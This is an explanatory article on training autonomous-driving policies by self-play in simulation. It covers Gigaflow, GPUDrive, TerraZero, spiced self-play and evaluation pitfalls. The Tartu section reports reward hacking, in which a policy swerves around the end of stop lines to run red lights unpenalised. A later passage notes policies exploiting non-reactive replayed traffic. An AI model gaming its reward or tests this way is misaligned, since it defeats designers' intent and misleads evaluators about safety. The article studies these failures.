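Replayed cars do not brake for the tested car, and cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brake for it too readily. Self-play replaces both with copies of the policy in training, so the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy. Self-play also needs no recordings of human driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained one network this way on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. The simulator and the resulting policy are both called Gigaflow.

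### A town with up to 150 road users

Gigaflow runs 38,400 separate worlds at once on eight data-centre graphics processors. For each world, it picks one of 128 maps, made by stretching, skewing and mirroring eight CARLA road networks. It places between 1 and 150 road users at random points on the road and gives each a random destination, often with a few waypoints on the way. Their sizes are also random, with lengths from 0.8 m (roughly a pedestrian) to 7 m (a delivery truck). Unscripted conflicts at junctions, traffic jams and tight merges arise because the random routes cross.

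Every 0.3 seconds, each road user receives an observation of its own speed and position in the lane, the nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 m. The observation does not include where the others are going. The shared policy turns each observation into one of 12 actions, which combine four possible changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. The simulator then moves all the road users, checks for contact and compiles the next observations. An episode lasts up to six minutes.

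The simulation deliberately includes some unreliable drivers. Up to 5% of road users occasionally stop receiving the positions of other vehicles, which imitates inattention, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments. Training excludes these drivers' experience, but the policy must still learn to avoid them.

A full training run has a trillion steps, each covering 0.3 seconds for one road user. That adds up to 9,500 years of driving at an average of about 19 km/h. The run took less than ten days, and at the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million km it cost less than $8,000 in computing.

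Some skills appeared only late in the run. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they sometimes merged from the far lane, and after 100 billion, they all got through without incident. Where road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, the cars needed the full trillion steps to become reliable.

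### What a collision costs

Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns a reward of 1. A collision earns

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

where *v* is the road user's speed in metres per second. The program draws the weight *α* at random between 0 and 3 for each road user at the start of an episode. Since a goal is worth exactly 1, the penalty can be read as a number of goals.

| Speed at impact | Most cautious driver (*α* = 3) | Most reckless driver (*α* = 0) |
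|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 3.2 goals | 0.2 goals |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4 goals | 1 goal |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 5 goals | 2 goals |

The most reckless driver can offset the penalty for a collision at 36 km/h by reaching one more waypoint, while the most cautious driver must reach four.

These weights also determine how long it is worth waiting to avoid a collision. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so reaching the next goal ten seconds later lowers the goal's value by about 3%. If only this goal and the collision penalty counted, a cautious driver at 36 km/h would gain from waiting ten seconds if doing so removed a collision risk of more than 0.8%. For the reckless driver, the threshold would be 3.3%.

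The program also draws separate weights for leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, uncomfortable acceleration and several other terms. Some drivers therefore run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each road user observes its own weights but nobody else's, so a car at a junction has to judge from an approaching car's movement whether that car will give way, and leave a margin. After training, a developer can set these weights to make the same network drive cautiously.

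Because future rewards were discounted, running a red light could also have yielded more reward than a long wait, even after the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. They found that the policy still waited at longer red lights in later tests.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Gigaflow learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and that most self-play driving experiments use. PPO trains two networks, each with three million parameters in Gigaflow. The actor is the shared policy. The critic, used only during training, estimates the discounted reward a road user will collect from its current situation onward.

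Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the critic's estimate is 1.5. The car turns too early, hits another car and ends up with −2.5. The difference, −4, is the advantage of that action, and the training program makes the action less likely in similar situations. If the car waits and receives the estimated 1.5, the advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

PPO also limits how far one round of training can move the policy. It maximises the average of

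$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),\qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

Here *A* is the advantage of action *a* after observation *o*, and *ρ* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps *ρ* between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain in that round. The limit is needed because the old policy collected the experience, which becomes less informative about the new policy as the two diverge.

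Most driving is uneventful, so the critic predicts it well and the advantages are close to zero. Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage is smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest ones. This filter removed about 80% of the experience and made training 2.3 times as fast. It also produced a better policy in a comparison that used less compute. Without the filter, the cars failed to reach up to 5% of their destinations in time.

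### Fifteen collisions in 1,118 scenarios

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy in nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA without further training. In nuPlan and Waymax, IDM controlled the surrounding cars, so these tests show how the policy handles unfamiliar traffic but not human drivers.

In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios (1.3%). The researchers examined each one and blamed none on the policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car's own outline. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was stationary or swerving, and in two, another road user ran a red light. nuPlan's automatic rule did count some collisions as the policy's fault, giving it 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, where 100 means none.

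The Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios (0.42%). A policy that Waymax's developers trained by reinforcement learning among IDM cars collided in 6.5% of episodes in similar traffic. Gigaflow's rate is below the 0.6% that Waymax records when it replays the human drives, so this test can hardly measure further improvement. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 104 of Gigaflow's collisions to unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the tested car, and 78 to scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. They considered the remaining five avoidable and the policy's fault.

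Each scenario covers less than 100 m, so the whole test covers at most 4,400 km. Those five collisions therefore amount to at least one every 880 km, counting only the ones that the policy's own developers blamed on it.

On Longest6, a set of longer routes in CARLA, the policy hit other vehicles 0.08 times per kilometre, or about once every 12 km. A hand-written driver with exact knowledge of all positions hit them 0.20 times per kilometre. The researchers attribute most of the policy's CARLA infractions to the simulator, including gridlock caused by its traffic and pedestrians who step into the road without reacting to anything.

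### Three million kilometres among copies

The policy drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents when driving among copies of itself, where an incident was any collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers, and one crash of any reported kind per 24,800 km for human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. The self-play figure does not measure the same thing as the police-reported figure, though it is several times larger.

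All 50 drivers in each test world ran the same network, with the collision weight at its maximum of 3. There were no reckless drivers, and the smallest vehicles were too wide to represent pedestrians. The roads came from the training environment, and vehicles averaged about 20 km/h. The simulator gave the network the positions of other vehicles, with each vehicle enlarged by 10 cm on every side as a safety margin. The network chose an action 15 times a second, compared with about three times in training. Human drivers, by contrast, have to notice other cars themselves, and many of those cars have drivers who are tired, drunk or in a hurry.

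The simulator also counts the lightest touch as a collision, while many minor bumps on real roads are never reported to the police. This makes the policy look worse, so not all the errors in the comparison favor it.

The test shows that the copies coordinate very well with one another, which is valuable in simulated traffic, but it cannot show that people would understand how they drive. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that are incompatible with human ones.

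When incidents are this rare, program errors can cause more of the recorded ones than bad driving does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly watched videos of the incidents, fixed the errors they found and retrained the network. Most of the remaining recorded departures from the road came from gaps between neighbouring lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide.

### A day on one graphics processor

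Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) tried self-play with far less computation in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. They wanted dependable simulated road users for testing other driving systems. Their policy had about 50,000 parameters and trained for 24 hours on one graphics processor.

The scenes were nine-second Waymo recordings without pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The shared policy drove up to 64 cars per scene. Each car started at a recorded car's starting point and had to reach that car's final position. It received +1 for arriving and −0.75 for each collision or for leaving the road, so a car that hit another once and still arrived received a total of +0.25.

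On 10,000 scenes the policy had not trained on, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road, averaged over scenes. Many of these cars started beside their goals and only had to stay put. Among cars that had to drive more than two metres, 99.40% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road, so the combined rate of collisions and road departures rises from under 0.8% to about 1.1%.

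At least one car collided, left the road or failed to arrive in 896 of the 10,000 scenes. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues put the crash rate at about one every 30 minutes of driving, far worse than a human driver's.

After training on 10,000 or more scenes, the policy did as well on new scenes as on familiar ones. The remaining failures clustered in roundabouts, tight corners and crowded junctions. The nine-second limit also contributed to these failures, because cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past others to arrive in time.

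Goals behind the car were rare in training. When the researchers moved the goals of 27 cars to places behind them, only 53.5% arrived and 10% collided. Fifteen minutes of extra training on the 13 altered scenes raised the arrival rate to 100%. This shows that the policy can learn a missing manoeuvre quickly, but not that it can use it elsewhere, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same 13 scenes.

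The experiment ran in an open-source simulator that *GPUDrive* (2024) introduced. It can simulate over a million steps per second, but far fewer when a network has to choose the actions and learn from them. Training on a consumer graphics processor runs at 30 million steps an hour, or about 8,300 per second. PufferDrive, a later open-source simulator, is faster. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) used it on a single Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre processor, to train on 1.5 billion steps in about nine hours, or about 46,000 per second.

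### Practising the right scenes

Gigaflow's filter discards uninformative moments after the simulator has already produced them. Another way to save computing is to avoid simulating uninformative scenes in the first place. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, built such a curriculum into GPUDrive. Their program gives each scene a score and replays high-scoring scenes more often. One of the seven scores they tried is

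$$p\,(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of cars that reach their goals. If half of them arrive, the score is 0.25. If nine out of ten arrive, it falls to 0.09, and a scene that every car or no car completes scores zero. Scores go out of date as the policy improves, so the program also returns to scenes that it has not used for a while.

With 1,000 training scenes, the best curricula reached 99% success on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than random selection and cut training time by 77%. With 80,000 scenes, they needed 72% fewer steps to reach the same success rate, but simply favoring scenes with many vehicles worked just as well.

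Success here means reaching the goal, even after a collision, so the 99% does not measure safety. A curriculum cannot make up for something missing from the reward. Koprulu and colleagues tried scores that favoured training scenes where the policy drove least like the recorded humans. Training sped up, but the driving did not become more humanlike, because the reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road.

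Self-play keeps crowded scenes difficult because the cars that improve after an update take new paths, which create new conflicts for the others.

### Roadworks, wrecks and jaywalkers

Random routes produce many junction conflicts but no roadworks. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, therefore adds scripted hazards to self-play. Its simulator fills real road maps with parked cars, crashed vehicles, traffic cones, pedestrians who cross away from crossings, and cars that follow IDM or a rule-based planner. The learned policy drives the remaining vehicles, with random reward weights as in Gigaflow.

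The scripted road users do not behave as the policy does, so the policy also has to learn to drive without relying on cooperation from copies of itself.

Wu and colleagues compared the speed and content of several simulators. In the table, a step is again one decision by one road user, and all speeds are for server-grade processors.

| Simulator | Learned road users | Traffic lights | Maps | Steps per second |
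|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive | Vehicles | No | Waymo | 22,000 on one processor |
| PufferDrive | Vehicles | No | Waymo | 745,000 on one processor |
| Gigaflow | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes | CARLA | 530,000 on eight processors |
| TerraZero | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes | Waymo, nuPlan, CARLA | 1.3 million on one, 2.8 million on eight |

The table lists Gigaflow's speed without the advantage filter. With the filter, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report 1.2 million steps per second, so TerraZero's lead is smaller than it appears in the table.

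On a standard set of nuPlan scenarios, TerraZero's policy scored 94.19 out of 100, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. It scored 99.02 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with Gigaflow's 98.4. TerraZero's lead was larger on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds roadworks, accident sites and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. It scored 70.87 on the benchmark's 80 official scenarios, while the best earlier planner scored 63.66. Wu and colleagues credit the scripted hazards, which resemble the test scenes. That is plausible, but they also chose TerraZero's reward weights separately for each benchmark, and the planners differ in many other ways.

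Rare situations remained more dangerous than ordinary ones. On a larger InterPlan set of 335 scenarios, the policy lost 4.5 points for at-fault collisions, compared with about one point in ordinary nuPlan traffic. It lost far more points for lack of progress, with a score of 67.1 out of 100, so it usually failed by getting stuck.

It is less clear how much of this success depends on self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that learned while controlling a single car with versions that also controlled up to ten surrounding vehicles. Their average performance across six closed-loop evaluations was about the same, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Both trained with a mixture of simulated traffic, which may already have supplied most of the variety self-play is supposed to add.

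Attempts to reproduce Gigaflow have had mixed results. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues describe an open-source version from the car parts supplier Valeo, the research institute KE:SAI and New York University. They report that it matches the benchmark results of Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero and needs one graphics processor, whereas Gigaflow used eight. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, for the streets of Tartu in Estonia, that fell short of Gigaflow's performance.

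### Self-play through a windscreen

All these policies receive exact lists of boxes and lanes. Realistic camera images are too slow to generate for self-play on this scale. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses crude images instead. Its simulator, Gigapixel, extends PufferDrive with a view from the driver's position in which vehicles are plain blocks, lane markings are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. It processes about 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. *Pictura* (2026) also applies self-play to views from the driver's position.

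Training has three stages:

1. A small teacher policy learns from lists of boxes, by self-play with random reward weights, over 25 billion steps.
2. A larger camera-based student drives every vehicle in Gigapixel. At each moment the program copies the scene, lets the teacher drive all the vehicles onward in the copy, and uses the resulting paths as the student's training targets. This takes 150 million steps.
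3. The program shows the network pairs of images, one from a real camera and one from Gigapixel, of the same scene. It adjusts only the image-processing part, until the real image produces nearly the same internal values as the crude one. The part that plans the path stays fixed.

Training with the teacher takes much less computing. In a test with a smaller network, the student reached a given driving score in about 1/3,000 of the steps needed for reinforcement learning directly from the images.

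Rowe and colleagues compared self-play with cloning of human drivers in two versions of the same network. One version proposes 64 paths and picks the best, and the other outputs a single path. They tested on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images of real places, and on the second version of NAVSIM, which scores short plans, some from the car's recorded position and some after shifting the car away from it. Higher scores are better on both.

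| | 64 paths, cloned | 64 paths, self-play | One path, cloned | One path, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM, all scenes | 35.7 | 38.5 | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| HUGSIM, hardest scenes | 32.5 | 21.6 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| NAVSIM no-collision score, recorded position | 98.8 | 99.4 | 96.1 | 90.2 |
| NAVSIM no-collision score, shifted position | 90.2 | 93.7 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

Self-play raised the overall HUGSIM score of both versions, and both avoided collisions better from shifted positions, which human recordings rarely contain. But from ordinary positions, the single-path version's collision-avoidance score fell from 96.1 to 90.2.

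In the hardest HUGSIM scenes, other vehicles try to cause a collision. The cloned 64-path network did better than the self-play network in these scenes, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to its tendency to drive fast and so outrun the attackers. The self-play network yielded and often got stuck. Across all HUGSIM scenes, the self-play network's average speed in a collision was 1.95 m/s (7 km/h), compared with 5.27 m/s (19 km/h) for the cloned network. A car at the higher speed has about seven times as much kinetic energy. These averages don't measure how often the cars collided, and a network that drives slowly and stops a lot would have a low average regardless.

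Self-play itself helped in this work, unlike in the DriveZero comparison. The single-path student scored 33.2 on HUGSIM when trained with self-play, and 30.1 when it had the same teacher but controlled only one car during training. Part of that gain may come from having more data, since every car in the scene supplies training examples in self-play.

Gigapixel's blocks leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting, so the policy cannot learn to handle them there. The teacher also receives the positions of vehicles hidden from the student's camera, so it may brake for a car behind a lorry, and the student then has to copy a reaction with no visible cause.

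### Trucks that learn from simulated traffic

PlusAI, which develops automated heavy trucks, says it uses self-play to train its driving system, SuperDrive. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, learned drivers fill simulated motorways with traffic, and SuperDrive learns from the merges, cut-ins and near misses. The company might have 60% of the simulated drivers change lanes at the same moment to make conflicts more frequent. SuperDrive also learns from more than 7 million miles of human driving, so unlike Gigaflow, it is not a pure self-play system.

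PlusAI claims that the training is taking SuperDrive's safety beyond human capability, but its statement contains no collision figures. The company also supplements the learned policy with a separate safety layer called Guardrails. The planner proposes several paths, and Guardrails checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.

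## Tests of self-play drivers among humans and on new roads

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a street with room to pass on either side, and each earns +1 for getting past and −1 for a crash. Both earn +1 if they both keep right or both keep left, and they crash if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Self-play settles on one side because every car runs the same network, but the reward doesn't favour either side. A policy that learned to keep left could avoid every crash with its copies and still drive into oncoming traffic in Boston, where people drive on the right.

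Self-play copies can differ from human drivers in more than which side of the road they use. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that copies may also pass much closer to each other than human comfort and reaction times allow. Copies also learn to hurry because discounting shrinks the reward for arriving later. A car that arrives after 3.8 seconds collects 0.68, while one that arrives after 6.4 seconds collects 0.53. People rarely value each second that much when they drive.

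### From copies to other traffic

Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a policy by plain self-play on 200 recorded scenes and tested it on 10,000 new ones. When the policy drove every car, 8.9% of the cars collided. When it drove one car and the rest repeated their recorded movements (log replay), the rate was 27.3%. In log replay on the training scenes, 40–65% of the cars whose recorded path crossed at least one other path collided.

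That policy had little training by later standards, but more training does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play policies for 100 billion steps and tested them throughout training on 1,000 Waymo scenes with many crossing paths, merges and close encounters. The policy trained with a simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions when driving among copies of itself. It had about ten times as many among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with no steady improvement during training, and its at-fault collision rate was highest in log replay.

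The table compares this policy with SMART, a network trained to imitate recorded traffic, and PDM, a rule-based planner. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its destination. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and lane-keeping.

| Tested driver | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | In log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
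| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |

The self-play policy leads SMART by 26 points in self-play traffic but by only one point among recorded human drivers. A developer who tested only in self-play traffic would greatly overestimate the advantage.

Random reward weights, as in Gigaflow, make the traffic in training more varied. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy this way for 100 billion steps and tested it in the same 1,000 scenes with eight kinds of traffic. The policy caused a collision in 3.8% of runs and ran out of time in 23.1%, often because it kept waiting for a gap. Switching the network to its aggressive setting raised the score from 58.5 to 69.9, but also at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 4.38%.

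Wei and colleagues then trained the policy on its failures. Their program rewinds a failed drive to an earlier moment and reruns the policy from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car arrives safely and causes no new or earlier crash for anyone else, and then trains the policy to drive that way in its normal setting. The method mainly taught the policy when to go, fixing 46% of the timeouts, compared with 5% for the same amount of ordinary self-play. At-fault collisions fell to 2.6%, but ordinary self-play reduced them slightly more, to 2.2%.

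### From Tartu to CARLA

Researchers at the University of Tartu want to put a self-play policy in a real car in their home city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from August 2026, reports their progress. They trained the policy on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of drivable lanes, including residential streets, roundabouts and junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in an area 200 by 200 m, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians who follow fixed paths.

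The researchers trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth of Gigaflow's size. The first, Deep Sets, condenses everything nearby into one short list of numbers and has a memory of earlier moments. The second, a Transformer, relates all the nearby objects to one another but receives information only about the current moment. Each trained for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. The Deep Sets network collected 630 years of driving in that time, and the slower Transformer collected 57.

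Before either policy could drive in CARLA, the researchers had to vary each training car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% and hide the variation from the policy. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

The table shows the results on the test routes of CARLA's first leaderboard, with violations and collisions per kilometre.

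| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Red-light violations | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two Tartu policies reached the same score in different ways. Deep Sets often failed to finish, while the Transformer got much further but collected more penalties. The Transformer's low score does not come from crashes. On three sets of routes, it hit other vehicles 0.02 to 0.10 times per kilometre, broadly similar to Gigaflow's 0.00 to 0.08. In Waymax, however, among IDM cars, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenarios, about five times Gigaflow's rate.

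The researchers watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. These violations come from a difference in definitions. The training program penalises a car only for touching a red stop line, whereas CARLA also penalises one that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

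The other 16% were cases of reward hacking, where the policy collects reward or avoids a penalty in a way the designer did not intend. The stop lines on the map span only the lane that enters the junction, so the policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go around the end of the line and run the red light without a penalty. An additional penalty for driving through the junction on red would close this loophole. The researchers could not explain why Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights, since its reward for traffic lights appears very similar.

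Tartu's map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers treated every such line as a yield line and gave no reward for stopping. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

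The policies sometimes relied on other drivers to make room or avoid a collision. They became blocked on 17% of routes, sometimes while overtaking with another car approaching, when both cars braked in time but neither then made room. Of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA, five were sideswipes, three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two followed a failure to yield at a four-way stop. In three others, a car hit it from behind. In some Waymax failures, the policy similarly moved into another car's lane, and that car did not avoid it.

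Wrong turns also affected the route-completion figures. On 45% of the routes, the policies turned the wrong way and left the route, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint.

A test on the Tartu map shows that a policy can look safe among its own copies while following a convention that human drivers don't share. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, both driven by the Transformer. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the main-road car gave way to the side-road car. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one case, so the way the copies settle who goes first has almost nothing to do with the road markings. A human driving the side-road car would wait for the main-road car, even as that car slowed down to give way.

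The policy's behavior at crosswalks is also poorly suited to real streets. It stopped for 39% of the pedestrians who stood waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove across in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. Passing behind works with simulated pedestrians on fixed paths, but a real pedestrian may hesitate or turn back.

### A pinch of human driving

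Cornelisse and colleagues use recorded human driving to choose among the habits that the reward allows. Their method, spiced self-play, has two stages.

The first stage trains a policy by behaviour cloning on a small set of recordings. The 30-minute version uses 200 Waymo scenes of nine seconds each, and clones only the movements of the Waymo car itself, which a human was driving. The cloned policy drives poorly. In log replay, it reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes.

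In the second stage, they freeze the cloned policy and train a new one from scratch by self-play. The new policy minimises

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

$L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual self-play loss, *τ* is the cloned policy, *π* is the new policy, and *λ* is 0.075. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the cloned policy's. The average covers the situations the new policy gets into, including ones no human in the recordings faced.

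Suppose a car at a junction can wait or go, and the cloned policy gives waiting a probability of 0.9. If the new policy also gives it 0.9, the divergence is zero. At 0.5 the divergence is 0.37, and at 0.1 it is 1.76, which adds 0.13 to the loss once multiplied by *λ*. A collision reduces the reward by 1, so the new policy can still depart from the cloned one when following it would cause a crash. When two habits earn about the same reward, the divergence term favours the human one.

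The table shows the results on new scenes. SMART is again the imitation model, here in a version that also had some closed-loop training.

| Training | Human data | Collisions among copies | Collisions in log replay | At-fault collisions in log replay | Off-road in log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
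| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained on 52 days of human data. More data hardly helped. But the car also left the road more than twice as often, so the combined failure rate fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

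The crashes that remained after spiced self-play were milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in speed that each at-fault collision would cause, a common predictor of injury. This change exceeded 15 mph (24 km/h) in 23% of the collisions after plain self-play and in 2% after spiced self-play. The spiced policy also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for plain self-play, and it kept larger gaps and cut in less.

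Collision rates depended on the number of training scenes as well as on human data. On the 200 most interactive test scenes, drivers trained by plain self-play caused collisions in 46% of log-replay runs after training on ten scenes, and in 4.9% after training on 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 50,000 scenes lowered the rate to 2.6%. Recorded scenes supply road layouts and starting positions even when training ignores how the people in them drove.

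### Weaker and stronger anchors

Cornelisse and Vinitsky had tried the same idea in 2024 under the name human-regularised PPO, also with 30 minutes of recordings. On new scenes, it cut collisions in log replay from 27.3% to 14.7%. Their simulator ran at only about 2,000 steps a second, so they trained the policy on 200 scenes for 140 million steps instead of 20 billion.

Departures from the road rose here too, from 7.0% to 9.3%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that departures became more frequent as the new policy was pulled more strongly towards the cloned one, because it copied some of the cloned policy's mistakes. Such copying may also explain the rise in spiced self-play.

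A better model of human driving might avoid this. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small cloned policy with a version of SMART trained on a large set of Waymo recordings. This reference model receives the positions of all the road users in the scene, whereas the policy receives only what is near its own car. Training rewards each action according to its probability under the reference model and also applies a KL penalty in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is largest when the policy favours actions that are very unlikely under the reference model. The policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth of the reference model's size.

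Chang and colleagues measured realism with Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark, which compares simulated agents' speeds, distances and road-keeping with recorded traffic. Plain self-play scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716, SPACeR 0.741 and the imitation model 0.766. Nearly all of SPACeR's gain came from the KL penalty, and the extra reward for likely actions had little effect. Training with a much smaller and less realistic reference model still produced a policy that scored about 0.73.

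However, a realism score is a weak guide to safety. Cornelisse and colleagues found that SMART scored higher for realism than their spiced policies (0.755 against 0.725) even though it collided more often. Chang and colleagues describe a simulated car that drove straight on, legally and safely, and lost points because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a policy that repeats the apparent collision scores higher than one that avoids it.

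### A new city from its map

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used behavior cloning to train a policy on human driving in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and tested it on Singapore's roads, where traffic keeps left. It reached its destination in 42% of cases. They then trained it further by self-play on Singapore's map, with a KL penalty that kept its behavior close to that of the Boston drivers. They used the city's speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of driving there. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on when they stopped training.

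Self-play on Boston's roads improved the policy's results in Singapore only modestly, so much of what the policy learns through self-play seems to depend on the streets where it trains.

Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of all drives to 0.9%, while those involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the reverse test, from Singapore to Boston, a policy cloned from Singapore driving kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on within four seconds. After self-play on Boston's map, it kept right.

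The map includes the direction of traffic, so it shows which side of the road to drive on. It contains much less about how people in a city merge or who gives way in a narrow street, and Wang and colleagues name local driving culture as a limitation. Their main test could not show whether the policy's driving fits local habits, because the policy drove all the moving cars.

### What a replayed driver cannot do

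Log replay is the main evidence that spiced self-play suits human traffic, even though replayed drivers cannot react. Some cut in so abruptly that a collision is unavoidable. Cornelisse and Vinitsky reviewed the failures of human-regularised PPO and attributed about 35% to a failure to anticipate the replayed drivers and another 35% to errors in the data, such as unreachable destinations.

The at-fault rule excludes many unavoidable collisions from the count, but it can make an improvement look larger than it is. With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by 1.4 percentage points, but all collisions fell by only 0.7. Collisions that the rule excuses therefore rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. This may be partly because the spiced policy takes longer to arrive and spends more time among cars that cannot brake for it.

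A recording also contains only one outcome of each negotiation. If the original driver let another car go first, that car will go first in every replay. A policy that goes ahead will crash, although the other driver might well have waited. Yielding will pass the test, even if the policy's hesitation might have confused a real person into stopping too. The test therefore measures whether the policy makes the same choice as the recorded driver at about the same time.

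A policy can even learn to exploit this predictability. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies among replayed cars, without self-play. These policies caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of log-replay scenes, fewer than any spiced policy, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes when they drove among copies of themselves. A very low collision rate in log replay may therefore mean only that the policy has adapted to traffic that never reacts.

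The benefit of spiced self-play is smaller in tests where the other traffic reacts. On the 200 most interactive scenes, 30 minutes of human data lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in log replay, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among IDM cars, which do react. With three hours of data, the rate among IDM cars was 3.6%, within noise of the 3.8% for plain self-play. The share of scenes completed without any incident was 89% both with and without the 30 minutes of data. IDM cars are not human drivers, so these results don't refute the log-replay result.

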